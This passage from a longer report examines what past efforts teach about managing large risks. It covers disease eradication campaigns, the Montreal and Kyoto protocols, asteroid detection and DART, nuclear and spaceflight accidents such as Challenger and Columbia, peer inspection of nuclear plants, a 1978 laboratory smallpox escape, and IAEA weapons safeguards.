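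Field staff also used their freedom in ways few people would defend now. An epidemiologist who worked in Bangladesh described breaking down doors and chasing villagers to vaccinate them. A government that copied the campaign's flexibility would need a way to prevent such coercion.

### How much the WHO explains

Biology probably limited what each programme could achieve. A smallpox team could see who was ill, vaccinate everyone nearby and move on, whereas a malaria team had to return to the same houses year after year while mosquitoes and parasites evolved resistance to its insecticides and drugs. Henderson did not think the smallpox success could be repeated against malaria with the tools then available.

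Organisation still mattered within those limits. Sri Lanka had been a model for training malaria specialists and reported only 17 cases in 1963. Malaria then worsened for four years without a response from the country's surveillance system, according to Nájera and colleagues, and an epidemic in 1968 and 1969 infected hundreds of thousands of people. Sri Lanka later tried again, and the WHO certified it free of malaria in 2016. *The Global Health System* notes that even the original programme had considerable success in 25 countries, though these were mainly islands, fairly rich countries and a few poor ones with good health services and seasonal malaria.

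Comparing the smallpox programme before and after 1967 is better than comparing smallpox with malaria, because the disease was the same and its biology cannot explain the change in results. After eight years of effort, smallpox was still circulating in 31 countries. The intensified campaign that began in 1967 then eradicated it in about ten years. But the campaign got new money, a new director, a better vaccine and a new method within a few years, so nobody can say how much each contributed. It also built on the vaccination that countries had already done.

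It is harder to say who deserves credit for this success. Henderson and his colleagues thought they had succeeded despite the WHO's procedures. They flew to outbreaks without travel approval and quietly bypassed the WHO's regional offices. One emergency request from Uganda for vaccine took five months to reach headquarters through the regional office. By then, Henderson's team had heard about the outbreak informally and dealt with it. The WHO's South-East Asia office turned down smallpox money because it disagreed with the programme. The WHO's director-general reportedly wanted an American in charge so that the Americans would be blamed when the campaign failed.

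A small team and its national partners therefore deserve at least as much credit for eradicating smallpox as the WHO does. A donor who funds the WHO today because of smallpox is relying on the record of people who left long ago. The participants' accounts of their own work, on which Cohen drew heavily, also warrant some caution, because officials who break rules and succeed are more likely to write memoirs than those who break rules and fail.

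### Polio as a test of transfer

People twice predicted the outcome of a WHO eradication campaign from the previous one, and both predictions were poor. In the 1960s, failures against malaria and other diseases made officials sceptical about eradicating smallpox. In the 1980s, the success against smallpox became part of the case for eradicating polio, as *Population Immunity and Polio Eradication* explains. *Collateral damage from violent incidents* recounts that some public health leaders came to see polio eradication as "all but inevitable".

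In 1988 the WHO's member states set out to eradicate polio by 2000 through the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, a partnership that includes the WHO, UNICEF and Rotary International. By 2000, annual cases had fallen from an estimated 350,000 to fewer than 3,000. But *A Risk Management Approach to Global Pandemics of Infectious Disease* counts "a dozen missed deadlines" over the next quarter-century. In October 2024 the WHO moved the deadline for stopping wild poliovirus to 2027.

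Afghanistan and Pakistan are the last two countries where wild poliovirus is endemic. Their programmes aimed to stop transmission by June 2026, according to their action plan (GPEI, 2025), but did not. Afghanistan had recorded 42 cases by 23 October 2026, twice its total for all of 2025 (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026). Pakistan had recorded 12 by 4 December (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026*, 2026). Fewer than 1% of infections cause paralysis, so those 54 cases imply at least 5,400 infections.

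This makes polio much harder to find than smallpox. *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024* (Wassilak, Mohamed and Bigouette, 2025) describes how health workers now test sewage for the virus as well as looking for paralysed children. In Pakistan, the share of sewage samples that tested positive rose from 5% in 2023 to 31% in 2024. A lack of detected cases can also be the result of poor surveillance. Nigeria found no wild poliovirus in 2015, but surveillance had almost ceased in areas that insurgents controlled, and cases reappeared in 2016.

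The weakened virus in the oral vaccine can spread among unvaccinated children and regain the ability to paralyse. In 2016 GPEI coordinated the removal of one of the vaccine's three strains from routine use. When outbreaks of that type followed, GPEI responded with a vaccine made from the same strain, and some poor-quality campaigns started new outbreaks.

The remaining obstacles are largely political. Authorities and insurgents in Afghanistan have repeatedly banned house-to-house vaccination. In Pakistan, vaccination workers have faced violence, partly because of rumours that followed a fake hepatitis B campaign linked to the killing of Osama bin Laden. Some staff mark children's fingers without vaccinating them, and reported coverage often exceeds 100%. A programme that began by removing a hazard now has to persuade hostile authorities and detect false reports, and its earlier experience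 only partly prepares it for this work.

GPEI solved some of these problems in north-eastern Nigeria, where it used satellite images to locate inhabited settlements, tracked vaccination teams by phone and recruited informants inside insurgent territory. The WHO certified its African region free of wild poliovirus in 2020. The same methods have not yet been enough to eliminate the virus in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

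Funding has become another threat. GPEI planned a 2026 budget of $786 million, 30% less than it originally intended. GPEI's *Investing in Humanity* (2025) reports that donors pledged almost $1.9 billion in December 2025, leaving a gap of $439 million. The Gates Foundation and Rotary together accounted for about 72% of the total, so GPEI relies heavily on two donors, as the malaria programme did on one. *World Polio Day* (Levin, 2026) reports that Britain has since decided to end its direct funding.

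GPEI has failed to meet its stated objective for 26 years, but it is one of the most successful health programmes ever in terms of the harm it has prevented. Which measure matters more depends on the hazard. Removing 99% of cases achieves most of the benefit if damage is proportional to the number of cases, but the last 1% matters enormously if a few surviving cases can restart the problem.

### How the Montreal Protocol works

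The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is perhaps the best example of successfully restraining other actors. It limits chemicals that destroy ozone, a gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and cleaning fluids.

Governments at first agreed only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. But the Montreal Protocol lets its members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without negotiating and ratifying a new treaty. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries. The new limits then bind all members. In 1990 members agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries brought their date forward to 1996. Members have not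 needed the voting rule, though it may have encouraged reluctant states to compromise.

Under the Montreal Protocol, expert panels review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. The technology panel has included engineers from companies that used CFCs, who could tell governments which uses could be phased out. Poorer countries got later deadlines and a fund, set up in 1990, that pays their extra costs of switching to substitutes. The fund has provided more than $4 billion, and richer and poorer countries have equal numbers of seats on its governing committee.

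The protocol also bans members from trading the controlled chemicals, such as CFCs, with countries that have not joined, so staying out became less attractive as more countries joined. Every UN member state now belongs.

Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out almost 99% of the chemicals it originally set out to eliminate. In a 2009 simulation of a world without controls, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. The protocol's scientific panel projected in its 2022 assessment that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica, if countries kept their commitments.

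These are model results, but direct measurements of the air confirm that concentrations of the main CFCs are falling. Scientists have also used the measurements to detect cheating that the members' own reports would not have revealed. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one CFC, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries declared almost no production. Other researchers traced about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had fallen sharply.

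### The Kyoto Protocol and the ease of the ozone problem

Ten years after Montreal, many of the same governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. It required richer countries to cut their combined emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Poorer countries had no binding limits. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew before it had to account for missing its target.

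As a penalty, a country that missed its Kyoto target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period. Canada avoided this by leaving the treaty. All 36 countries that stayed in with binding targets met them, nine by buying credits for reductions elsewhere. Much of the reduction in their emissions came from the collapse of Soviet-bloc industry in the early 1990s, before the treaty existed. The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose by more than half between 1990 and 2012, so members' compliance was a poor measure of the treaty's success.

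CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. In 2007 Guus Velders and colleagues estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cut greenhouse gas emissions in 2010 by five or six times the Kyoto Protocol's target reduction.

Montreal was better designed than Kyoto, but it may have succeeded more because ozone loss was a much easier problem than climate change. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, with DuPont alone making about a quarter, and they could sell the substitutes. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and no company could replace them in ten years. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the United States supported Montreal because its own estimates showed large benefits to Americans at a low cost, and rejected Kyoto because its estimates showed the opposite.

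The argument that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because its problem was easy is strong, but it treats that ease as fixed. In 1987 nobody knew how cheap substitutes for CFCs would be. Companies had little reason to develop them while CFCs remained legal, and the prospect of strict limits created a market for them. Electronics manufacturers had cleaned circuit boards with a CFC that they thought was hard to replace. Many then found that they could clean with water or skip the cleaning, sometimes saving money. The treaty and its technology panel probably made the problem easier, though it was already easier than the one Kyoto's negotiators faced.

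The protocol's members later used it to address part of the climate problem. Many manufacturers had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage ozone but do warm the climate. In 2016 the members agreed to cut HFCs by more than 80% over about three decades. The protocol could take on this work because it involved the same kinds of companies, equipment and officials. This is evidence that success can carry over to a closely related task, but it gives little reason to think that the protocol could have managed coal and oil.

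### Finding asteroids

Unlike disease campaigns and treaties, asteroid surveys let researchers estimate how much of the risk remains. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding, within ten years, 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km across, which could cause a global catastrophe. Surveys reached the goal two or three years late. In 2011, after observations with an infrared space telescope, NASA estimated that there were 981 asteroids of this size and that astronomers knew of 911, or 93%.

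Even this target depended on an estimate of how many asteroids there were. A 1992 report for NASA had put the number at about 2,100, and by that figure the 911 discoveries would have been only 43%. An agency can therefore get closer to a percentage target by finding more asteroids or by learning that fewer exist.

Asteroids of this size strike Earth roughly once every 500,000 years, which gives a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century. None of the known ones is on course to hit in the next century, so the remaining risk comes from the undiscovered 7% and is about 1 in 70,000. The surveys lowered the estimated risk without deflecting any asteroids, by showing that most of the possible impacts were not going to happen. If an asteroid had been on course to hit, they would probably have given decades of warning.

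In 2005 Congress set NASA a harder target, to find 90% of asteroids at least 140 m across by the end of 2020. Astronomers think there are about 25,000 of these. They had found only about 40% by the deadline, and still less than half by 2025. NASA was doing the same kind of work as before, but an asteroid 140 m across reflects only about one-fiftieth as much sunlight as one 1 km across with the same surface at the same distance. Funding also did not rise enough to match the difficulty. NASA's programme for near-Earth objects received only about $4 million in 2009, although this had risen to $40 million by 2014.

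NASA's main plan for meeting its missed 2020 target is the NEO Surveyor telescope, which will detect asteroids by their heat and so find dark ones more easily. In 2022 NASA delayed the mission by about two years to free money for other work. It has been aiming to launch no earlier than September 2027 and has committed to launching by June 2028. NASA expects the telescope to find about two-thirds of asteroids in the 140 m class within five years and to bring the total found to 90% in roughly a decade, which would meet that target in the late 2030s.

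### What DART adds

The DART spacecraft weighed a little under 600 kg and hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 m across, at roughly 6 km a second. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds in the time Dimorphos takes to circle its larger companion, and the actual change was more than 25 times that. The impact threw rock off the surface, and the recoil added to the push on the asteroid. The total push was probably about 3.6 times what the spacecraft alone would have given, with a plausible range from 2.2 to 4.9 because nobody yet knew the asteroid's mass precisely.

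Yet the speed of Dimorphos changed by only about 2.7 mm a second. For an asteroid on a roughly circular orbit around the Sun, a push along its path has this effect over many years:

displacement ≈ 3 × change in speed × time

The factor of 3 arises because a small change in speed also changes the size of the orbit and how long the asteroid takes to complete it. Ten years after a push like DART's, an asteroid the size of Dimorphos would be about 2,600 km from where it would otherwise have been. Earth's radius is about 6,400 km, so a push from a single spacecraft like DART might need about 25 years to turn a direct hit into a miss. A heavier spacecraft, or several spacecraft, could do it sooner, but either would still work best with many years of warning.

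### Good organisations and easy problems

The successful programmes measured the hazard itself as well as their own activity, a habit that another organisation could copy. Smallpox teams learned to look for remaining outbreaks instead of counting vaccinations, ozone scientists sampled the air, and astronomers estimated how many asteroids they had missed. The malaria programme put great weight on spraying every house with insecticide, but resistance could spread even when every house had been sprayed. Good measurement is not enough on its own, since the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) tests sewage for the virus and has still not eradicated polio.

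They also changed their plans when the evidence changed. The WHO replaced mass vaccination with targeted vaccination, and the Montreal Protocol's members tightened its limits within three years of signing. Rigid planning damaged the malaria programme. Flexibility is easy to recommend in hindsight, though, because historians describe changes of plan that failed as inconsistent rather than flexible.

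Paying for work in poorer countries also helped. Small grants led governments to start smallpox campaigns, and the ozone fund gave poorer countries a reason to accept limits on chemicals that richer ones had used for decades. This approach looks fairly safe to copy wherever one country's neglect endangers the rest.

The problems themselves also made success easier. No government wanted to keep smallpox circulating, and no company made money from asteroid impacts. Smallpox caused a visible rash, and CFCs stayed in the air long enough for distant stations to detect them. Unlike mosquitoes, insurgents and illegal CFC producers, the smallpox virus and the ozone layer did not adapt to the campaigns. An organisation working on an engineered pathogen or a dangerous technology could copy the smallpox campaign's cash advances and the Montreal Protocol's voting rule, but it may face an opponent who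 profits from the hazard and can hide it.

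## Accidents and near misses in space, nuclear and biological work

The people who run reactors, nuclear arsenals and high-security laboratories have to avoid disaster for as long as these exist, whereas a campaign against a disease can finish. Years without a disaster are only weak evidence of safety, so researchers have looked inside these organisations for better signs. They disagree about whether good management can make the most dangerous technologies safe.

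### Two theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the pessimistic theory after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that interactive complexity and tight coupling make a technology prone to accidents. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand, and tight coupling if trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, 2011). Perrow thought that systems with both properties would have accidents however well people ran them, and that nobody should build such a system if its accidents would be catastrophic.

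The usual remedy is redundancy, or adding backup safeguards, but it helps much less when the safeguards are not independent. If two safeguards each fail one time in 100, but one in ten failures of the first also disables the second, both will fail about one time in 900 instead of one in 10,000. A safeguard can also cause an accident. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for extra safety broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

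In the 1980s a group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity grid, which seemed to have far fewer serious accidents than Perrow's theory would suggest. The group called these high-reliability organisations. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features that researchers credit for the good results, including redundancy, constant training, learning from near misses, and giving authority to whoever is closest to the danger. For example, even a junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck can stop a landing.

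Dulac and colleagues doubt that these organisations refute Perrow. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and enough distance between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere. Roberts's test for high reliability was also very easy to pass. An organisation qualified if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times and did not. Nearly every chemical plant still operating would qualify, because one can imagine a catastrophe there at almost any second.

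Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because engineers can often remove a hazard or simplify a design instead of adding another backup. If they are right, anyone judging a laboratory or a reactor should ask both how good the staff are and how much time they would have to correct a mistake.

### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly secret records on American nuclear weapons. These weapons were a hard test for Perrow's theory because the armed forces had plenty of money, strict discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and had never had an accidental nuclear explosion.

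On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a bear climbing the fence, mistook it for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. This triggered alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wrongly wired alarm sounded the order for fighters armed with nuclear missiles to take off. The pilots had been told to expect no drills, so they believed that war had begun. Duluth then reported a false alarm, and an officer at Volk Field drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop the planes.

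Sagan devotes a chapter to another accident, in Greenland. The United States had a radar station at Thule to warn of Soviet missiles, and kept a bomber circling above it. If the base went silent, the bomber's crew could say whether it had been attacked or had just lost its radio link. On 21 January 1968, seat cushions near a heating vent in the bomber's cabin caught fire. Six of the crew parachuted to safety and one died. The plane, which carried four hydrogen bombs, crashed on the sea ice about 12 km from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Had the plane hit the radar station, both would have gone silent together, much as they would in a Soviet attack, so the bomber the Air Force had added as a safeguard against false alarms could have caused one.

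In *Limits of safety*, a short summary of this research, Sagan gives three reasons why nuclear weapons organisations can't be fully safe. Redundant devices often share hidden weaknesses, failures spread quickly, and people's loyalty to their own unit discourages learning from accidents.

La Porte replied that the Berkeley group had never promised freedom from accidents, but had described how some organisations did better than anyone expected and how much effort it took. A defender of the armed forces could add that the safeguards worked, since the fighters stayed on the ground and the bombs did not produce a nuclear explosion. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute. Every accident seems to support it, and no safe period counts clearly against it because it gives no expected accident rate. Sagan's evidence is good enough to show that extra safeguards can backfire, but is much weaker support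 for the claim that a catastrophe is inevitable.

### Challenger

NASA's space shuttle programme is the best-documented case of people mistaking a run of successes for proof of safety. On 28 January 1986, hot gas leaked through a joint in one of Challenger's booster rockets. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the booster joint, and the designers had not expected hot gas to touch them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem back to a 1977 test, in which the joint opened slightly under pressure instead of closing. A NASA engineer, Leon Ray, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned about 1.3 mm into an O-ring. As damage recurred on later flights, NASA and the booster's manufacturer,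 Morton Thiokol, raised their limit for how much was acceptable.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way NASA engineers came to accept damage to shuttle seals. Each time a shuttle came home safely with a damaged seal, they treated the damage as part of normal experience and compared the next case with it. Vaughan argued that most of them followed NASA's rules as they understood them and did not knowingly take reckless risks with lives.

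The Presidential Commission put more emphasis on failed communication. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall centre, reports that Thiokol engineers warned on the eve of the launch that cold weather could disable the O-rings, but their own executives and NASA managers overruled them. The Commission found that the people who made the final decision did not know about this advice or about the recent trouble with the joint. It also heard many hours of testimony in which nobody mentioned NASA's safety staff. These explanations call for different remedies, because better communication would help more if managers lacked the facts than if everyone who had the facts had grown used to them.

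The flight record contained a warning about low temperatures. The O-rings had suffered damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. On the eve of the launch, the engineers mainly compared flights that had damage, which hid the pattern.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. The 24 successful flights before Challenger could not show which estimate was closer, because even at 1 in 100 there was a 79% chance of 24 successes. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in total and lost two shuttles, or about 1 per 68 flights.

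### Columbia

The second loss came on 1 February 2003, when Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven crew. Foam from the fuel tank had hit its left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) estimated that foam came off the same part of the tank on about one flight in ten. Yet before the previous shuttle launch, NASA's safety office had put the chance that the foam there would stay on at 99%. Its calculation left out three known earlier cases of foam loss and made no allowance for flights without usable pictures.

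NASA had also come very close to losing the shuttle Atlantis in 1988, when debris made 707 dents in it and knocked off a heat-resistant tile. The tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate, which may have stopped the heat from burning through. The Atlantis crew inspected the damage with a camera while in orbit. When engineers asked for pictures of Columbia's wing in 2003, managers refused.

The engineers studying Columbia used a computer model that predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. They discounted the result because the model had overestimated damage in tests. But those tests used pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and the piece that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger.

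The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had never fixed the organisational failings behind the loss of Challenger. But such failings are easier to see in hindsight. Dulac and colleagues report that NASA had granted more than 3,000 waivers covering the shuttle's roughly 4,000 most critical parts, allowing flights despite unresolved problems. With so many known problems, investigators would probably have found an ignored warning whichever part failed. Inquiries also study organisations that had accidents, so they can't show how many others have the same habits but haven't had an accident.

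In 1996 NASA's outside safety panel found no unacceptable risk in a plan to hand more of the shuttle work to a contractor, but in 1999, before the Columbia accident, a review team warned that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify taking greater risks. After the accident, NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble, but the investigators found that this was untrue. An evaluator who relied on managers' accounts of their safety culture could easily have been misled. La Porte, in *NASA Cultures*, calls culture a "slippery concept", which is a problem for anyone who wants to copy a good one.

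### Experiments on near misses

Other people also make the NASA managers' mistake of treating a near miss as a success. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to judge a fictional manager of an uncrewed spacecraft who, under time pressure, had skipped a peer review and failed to investigate a possible design flaw. Each participant read one of three versions, in which the manager made the same decisions but the outcome differed. In one, the mission went well. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the Sun happened to be in the right position. In the third, the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and significantly lower after the loss.

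In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely dust storm. They gave everyone the same data on failures but told only some about earlier near misses. The participants who knew about the near misses chose the riskier option more often because the danger felt smaller to them.

It is reasonable to change your mind somewhat after a lucky escape. Suppose you think a storm has either a 10% or a 40% chance of wrecking the rover, and consider these equally likely. Your overall estimate is 25%. If the rover survives one storm, you should lower this to 22%. If you already know the chance is 40%, the rover's survival shouldn't change your estimate.

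Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a follow-up by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and were more careful when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Leaders may be able to encourage the second view. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010 that had problems. NASA was better at recognising near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the project's importance. The study did not assign leaders at random, so something else about those periods could explain the difference.

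A donor reviewing an organisation's past projects is in much the same position as Dillon and Tinsley's participants. One remedy is to judge the decisions before learning how the projects turned out.

### SUBSAFE and NASA's attempt to learn from it

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, a popular model for safety reformers, began after the submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board. Sullivan (2003) gives the Navy's view of the cause in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to the sea. The shipyard had tested 145 of them and found 14% below standard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in all. A joint probably burst, the flooding shut down the reactor, and ice blocked the system that should have brought the submarine to the surface.

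SUBSAFE covers only keeping water out of a submarine and recovering if it floods. Inspectors will not certify a submarine without written proof that workers used the right materials and did the work and the tests correctly. The managers responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive the rules on their own.

NASA began studying the programme in August 2002. The interim report by NASA (2002) appeared on 20 December, four weeks before Columbia's last launch, and described differences that now look ominous:

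| | Navy submarines | Space shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets technical rules | A central engineering office | Programme managers, within general policies |
| Tracing critical parts back to their records | Routine before certification | Only when a specific problem arises |
| Training on past disasters | Every year, using Thresher and Challenger | No formal training on Challenger |

Sullivan told Congress that the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, Scorpion, which had no SUBSAFE certificate. This comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because submarines had already become safer. The Navy lost only three between 1946 and 1963, and two of those losses followed a battery explosion and a collision, which the programme was not meant to prevent. Even at that slower rate, though, it would have lost another six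 or seven by 2003. Some direct evidence came in 2005, when the submarine San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed and still managed to surface, which is the kind of recovery SUBSAFE prepares submarines for.

SUBSAFE also came close to repeating NASA's mistake. Reviews in the mid-1980s found what Sullivan calls "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", and people had begun to treat the programme's standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy discovered this because it audited the programme without waiting for another submarine to be lost.

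The Columbia investigators wanted NASA to copy the Navy by giving an independent engineering authority sole power to grant waivers. But NASA found that the Navy's reactor programme, unlike SUBSAFE, made safety everyone's job and kept design, operation and safety under one director. The reactor programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Two programmes with good records therefore differ in how separate they keep their safety staff, although neither lets a manager waive a safety rule to save money.

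After the Columbia accident, NASA reformed its engineering oversight. On the next flight, in July 2005, another large piece of foam came off the tank but missed the shuttle. After further repairs, NASA flew the shuttle until 2011 without another loss, for a total of 22 safe flights after Columbia. Even if the risk had stayed at its earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been about two in three.

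### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

After the Three Mile Island accident, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. INPO sends teams, including staff from rival companies, to inspect and grade each plant about every two years. It keeps the grades confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. In a 1994 book, the political scientist Joseph Rees called the companies "hostages of each other" because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against them all.

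Peer pressure was sometimes not enough on its own. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the top executives left.

American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. Sudden automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year to fewer than one. These are good signs, because both measures depend on avoiding breakdowns. But stricter government rules and new owners at some struggling plants may also have contributed. Every American nuclear operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. INPO's inspections also failed to prevent a dangerous lapse at the Davis-Besse plant in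 Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through about 15 cm of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

INPO would be easiest to copy in an industry with few companies, a shared reputation to protect and a regulator that can close a site. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens fail at least the first condition, because thousands of universities, companies and government bodies run them.

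### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954, when the American nuclear power industry barely existed, Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of both promoting and regulating it. The agency did both until the mid-1970s. As companies ordered more reactors, critics accused the agency of going easy on them. At hearings in 1972 and 1973 on emergency cooling systems, some of the agency's own experts said it had dismissed their doubts.

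Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and another new agency took over research and development. The change was made partly for safety, but after the oil crisis of 1973 the government also wanted a single agency to develop new sources of energy.

The split did not bring quick results. Three Mile Island happened four years after the new regulator opened, and the presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional attitude survived at the agency. This is not surprising, because many of the same people still worked there. Japan offers some support for separation. When three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011, the country's nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and investigators blamed the close ties between the regulator and the industry. The American navy's reactor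 programme is a counterexample, since the same director develops reactors and is responsible for their safety, although that director does not have to win customers for them.

A government setting up a regulator for a new technology therefore has good reason not to make it promote that technology as well, but should not expect much from just renaming and moving the regulator. Separate funding and staff whose careers don't depend on the industry may matter as much, though the American split did not test them separately.

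### An escape of smallpox

In August 1978, ten months after the last natural case of smallpox, a medical photographer named Janet Parker caught the disease in Birmingham, England. She worked on the floor above a university laboratory that studied the virus. Parker died in September. Her mother also caught smallpox but survived.

A government inquiry led by the microbiologist Reginald Shooter concluded that the virus had come from the laboratory, probably through a ventilation duct. Others have disputed the route, and a court later acquitted the university of breaking safety law. The inquiry also found serious failures of oversight. British inspectors had twice allowed the work to continue in inadequate facilities. The head of the laboratory had told the WHO that work was decreasing, when it was increasing because staff were hurrying to finish before the laboratory closed.

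Biological work still has weaker reporting than spaceflight or nuclear power. NASA recorded damage after every shuttle flight, and the American nuclear regulator publishes reports of serious faults at individual plants. American laboratories must report possible releases of the most dangerous pathogens, but the government mainly publishes yearly totals. They filed roughly 200 reports a year in the late 2010s, mostly about possible exposures that made nobody ill. No international body collects such reports from all countries, so a laboratory with no known accidents may be safe, or its staff may have failed to notice or report accidents.

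Smallpox had probably escaped from Birmingham's laboratory before. In 1966 a mild form of the disease infected dozens of people in the region, and the first known patient was another photographer who worked in the same part of the medical school. Nobody seriously considered the laboratory as the source until the inquiry into Parker's death 12 years later.

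## Histories of weapons inspection and disarmament bodies

The head of Birmingham's smallpox laboratory misled the WHO about its work, but was not hiding a weapon. Weapons inspectors deal with governments that might be hiding one. They can fail either by missing cheating or by finding it when nobody is willing to stop it.

Three treaties cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the bodies that support them differ enormously in size:

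| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Power to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | About 2,500, including roughly 300 inspectors | Over €400 million, more than a third of it for inspections | Yes |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | About 500 | About €70 million | Yes |
| Support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention | 3 or 4 | About $1.4 million in the late 2010s | No |

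### How nuclear safeguards work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire them and must accept IAEA checks, known as safeguards.

A government starts by declaring all its nuclear material and giving the IAEA the design of each plant that handles it. The plants then keep accounts of what comes in and goes out. At least once a year, staff usually stop work to measure everything on site, and the IAEA works out whether anything is missing:

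missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material rarely match exactly, because no measurement is perfect. For planning purposes, the IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as enough for a bomb. At a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error would be 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

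Inspectors also visit to compare the accounts with the material. Suppose a store holds 100 containers and the government has secretly emptied ten. Inspectors who measure 20 at random have about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the empty ones. But they can't find material in a building they don't know about.

If the inspectors find a discrepancy, or a government refuses to let them in, the IAEA's director-general tells its board of 35 countries. The board can rule that the government has broken its agreement and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto the sanctions, and they are the same five countries that the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons.

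### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty early, and inspectors regularly visited the sites it declared. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that it had been running a large secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a complex they had been visiting. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Iraq had a weapon design and about 36 kg of weapons-grade uranium, and may have been less than a year from its first test.

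The uranium was mainly foreign reactor fuel that the IAEA knew about. Inspectors correctly found it all in place in November 1990, but their check did not reveal that Iraq planned to turn it into a bomb before their next visit.

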